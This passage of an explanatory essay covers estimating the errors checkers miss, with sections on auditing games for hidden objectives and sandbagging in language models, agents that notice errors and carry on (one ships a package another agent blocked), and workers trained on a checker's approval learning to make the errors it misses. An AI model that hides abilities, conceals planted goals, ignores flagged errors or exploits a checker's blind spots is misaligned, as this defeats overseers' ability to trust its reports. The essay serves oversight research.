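Here m is 0.4 and v is 0.09, so the estimate is 64% of the true number of errors. This underestimate also inflates the conditional detection rate, which is the share of one checker's missed errors that the other finds. The second checker missed 60 errors and the first found 15 of them, so the true rate is 25%. Anyone who relied on the estimate of 64 errors would think the second had missed only 24, and would calculate a rate of 62.5%.

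The bias can go the other way if the checkers have opposite strengths. If each checker has a 0.7 chance of finding the errors that the other has only a 0.1 chance of finding, each still finds 40, but they have only 7 in common, so the estimate is 229.

The formula probably gives underestimates when the checkers are language models. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models asked for the limitations of research papers tended to name the same ones, while human experts named different, complementary ones. Two such models' lists would overlap heavily, so the formula would give a low estimate of how many limitations were left to find.

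Splitting the errors into easy and hard groups removes the bias in theory. In the example, the easy group gives 35 × 35 / 24.5 = 50 and the hard group gives 5 × 5 / 0.5 = 50. However, the two checkers would find the same hard error only about once in every two reviews. In the other reviews, c is zero and the formula gives no estimate. Between similar checkers, a small overlap therefore means that many errors remain, but a large overlap doesn't show that few remain, because both checkers may have found only the easy ones.

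### People who rarely see an error

People's detection rates depend on how often there is something to find, unlike the fixed rates used so far. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching images become much less accurate when the target is rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in a game where people looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

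Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the routine work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% of scans to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms (27% against 20%), although that difference could be due to chance.

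All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, so those seven were visible. The sessions differed in more than how rare cancer was, because the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result, since radiologists should be more motivated when the patients seem real.

Researchers disagree about why rarity has this effect. People may stop searching sooner or require stronger evidence before reporting a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped,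 and they also increased false alarms.

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting targets helps people find real ones. Students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped them find more of the real ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had been planted.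 Planting guns may therefore do little to help a screener find explosives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its title that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

These results complicate the use of planted errors to measure a reviewer's miss rate. The 50 extra displays raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%, which changed the conditions the test was supposed to measure. To measure the miss rate in ordinary work, a tester has to plant errors slowly, as Evans and colleagues did, and wait months for the result. A language model that reads each item in a new session may avoid this effect, because it has no record of how often recent items contained errors. The log-checking game suggests that an agent that remembers earlier episodes may still be affected.

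### Searching a model for a planted objective

Testers can plant a flaw in a model instead of in a single piece of work. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and other teams try to discover it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward. People can play the same game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

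Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat the exercise many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or writing programs that return stored answers to tests. They used two ways to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the models not to confess, giving 56 models. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%.

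How a behaviour was planted mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with conversation alone. A laboratory that tested its tools only on the easiest group would be far too confident in them.

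These success rates do not measure false alarms. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. An operator auditing an ordinary model would receive ten guesses and would not know which, if any, were right.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models to measure false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Of five models, two had learned to sandbag. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three harmless models, so they classified only one of the five correctly. In a second phase, they could train the models. Training on a single worked example restored a sandbagger's hidden ability, but it sometimes improved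 harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but without the harmless ones, finding one of two sandbaggers would have looked like a moderate success.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. Their conversation scored 85.7% as well as the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a gentler training method. One auditing tool, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. The damage may therefore have made that tool look worse than it is.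 Other ways of planting behaviour leave obvious traces inside the model, which would make some tools look better.

### Errors that agents notice and leave alone

A checker can find an error without any agent acting on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs step by step. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

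In 29 of the runs, an agent or tool flagged that something was wrong. No response fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. Usually, the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one, so the same problem returned in another form. A language model did the tracing, so the exact counts are uncertain, but these runs show that better detection alone would not have been enough.

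*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in more than 2,500 runs with newer models. The agents worked for different people or organisations, some with shared goals and some with opposed ones. No agent in any run went back to a source on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. In one software task, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped it anyway. A test of the security agent alone would have recorded a success. The researchers relied partly on automated labelling and don't say how common each failure was.

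The share of errors a system corrects is the product of the success rates of several steps. Suppose a checker reports 80% of errors, other components act on half of its reports, and their repairs work 75% of the time. The system then corrects 30% of errors (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75). Improving the checker so that it reports 95% of errors raises this to 36%, while getting the other components to act on 90% of its reports raises it to 54%. To test the whole process, a tester can plant an error in a running system and see whether it remains in the final output.

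The final score is not enough to tell whether a checker works. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tasks, two agents settled a dispute over a service failure, and the result passed all ten outcome checks. Yet the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information and scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct. A tester who plants an error therefore has to look for that error directly.

### Testing again after each round of training

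A checker's detection rate measures how well it catches a particular worker's errors, so further training of the worker can make the rate out of date even if the checker stays the same. Suppose a checker finds 90% of type A errors and 20% of type B errors. Training rewards the worker for output the checker approves, so type A errors become rare. Type B errors usually get through, and the worker may learn to make more of them if they save effort or raise its score.

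| | Type A errors | Type B errors | Errors reported | Errors missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 76 | 24 | 76% |
| After some training | 8 | 20 | 11 | 17 | 40% |
| After more training | 8 | 60 | 19 | 49 | 28% |

By the last row, the worker makes fewer errors than at the start and the checker reports only a quarter as many, but the number it misses has doubled. An operator who watched only the checker's reports would think quality had improved greatly.

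*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, reaches a similar conclusion about training in which a checker's verdicts provide the reward. The harm from a checker's mistakes depends less on how common they are than on whether the worker can find and repeat them. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, whereas wrongly approving a kind of output that the worker can reproduce may stop progress or make performance collapse. Because the mistakes change as the worker improves, the survey warns that accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to reliability during it. It recommends measuring the checker's accuracy on the worker's current output and deliberately attacking the checker, as Anil and colleagues did with their verifier.

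If the checker is also being trained, its own changes are a reason to retest it, because verifier collapse can make it useless within a few hundred training steps. Each test needs new errors from the latest worker's output, judged against external ground truth where possible. The tester also has to keep those errors out of training. Otherwise the checker may learn to recognise them individually, and its detection rate on the test will rise without any improvement in actual use.
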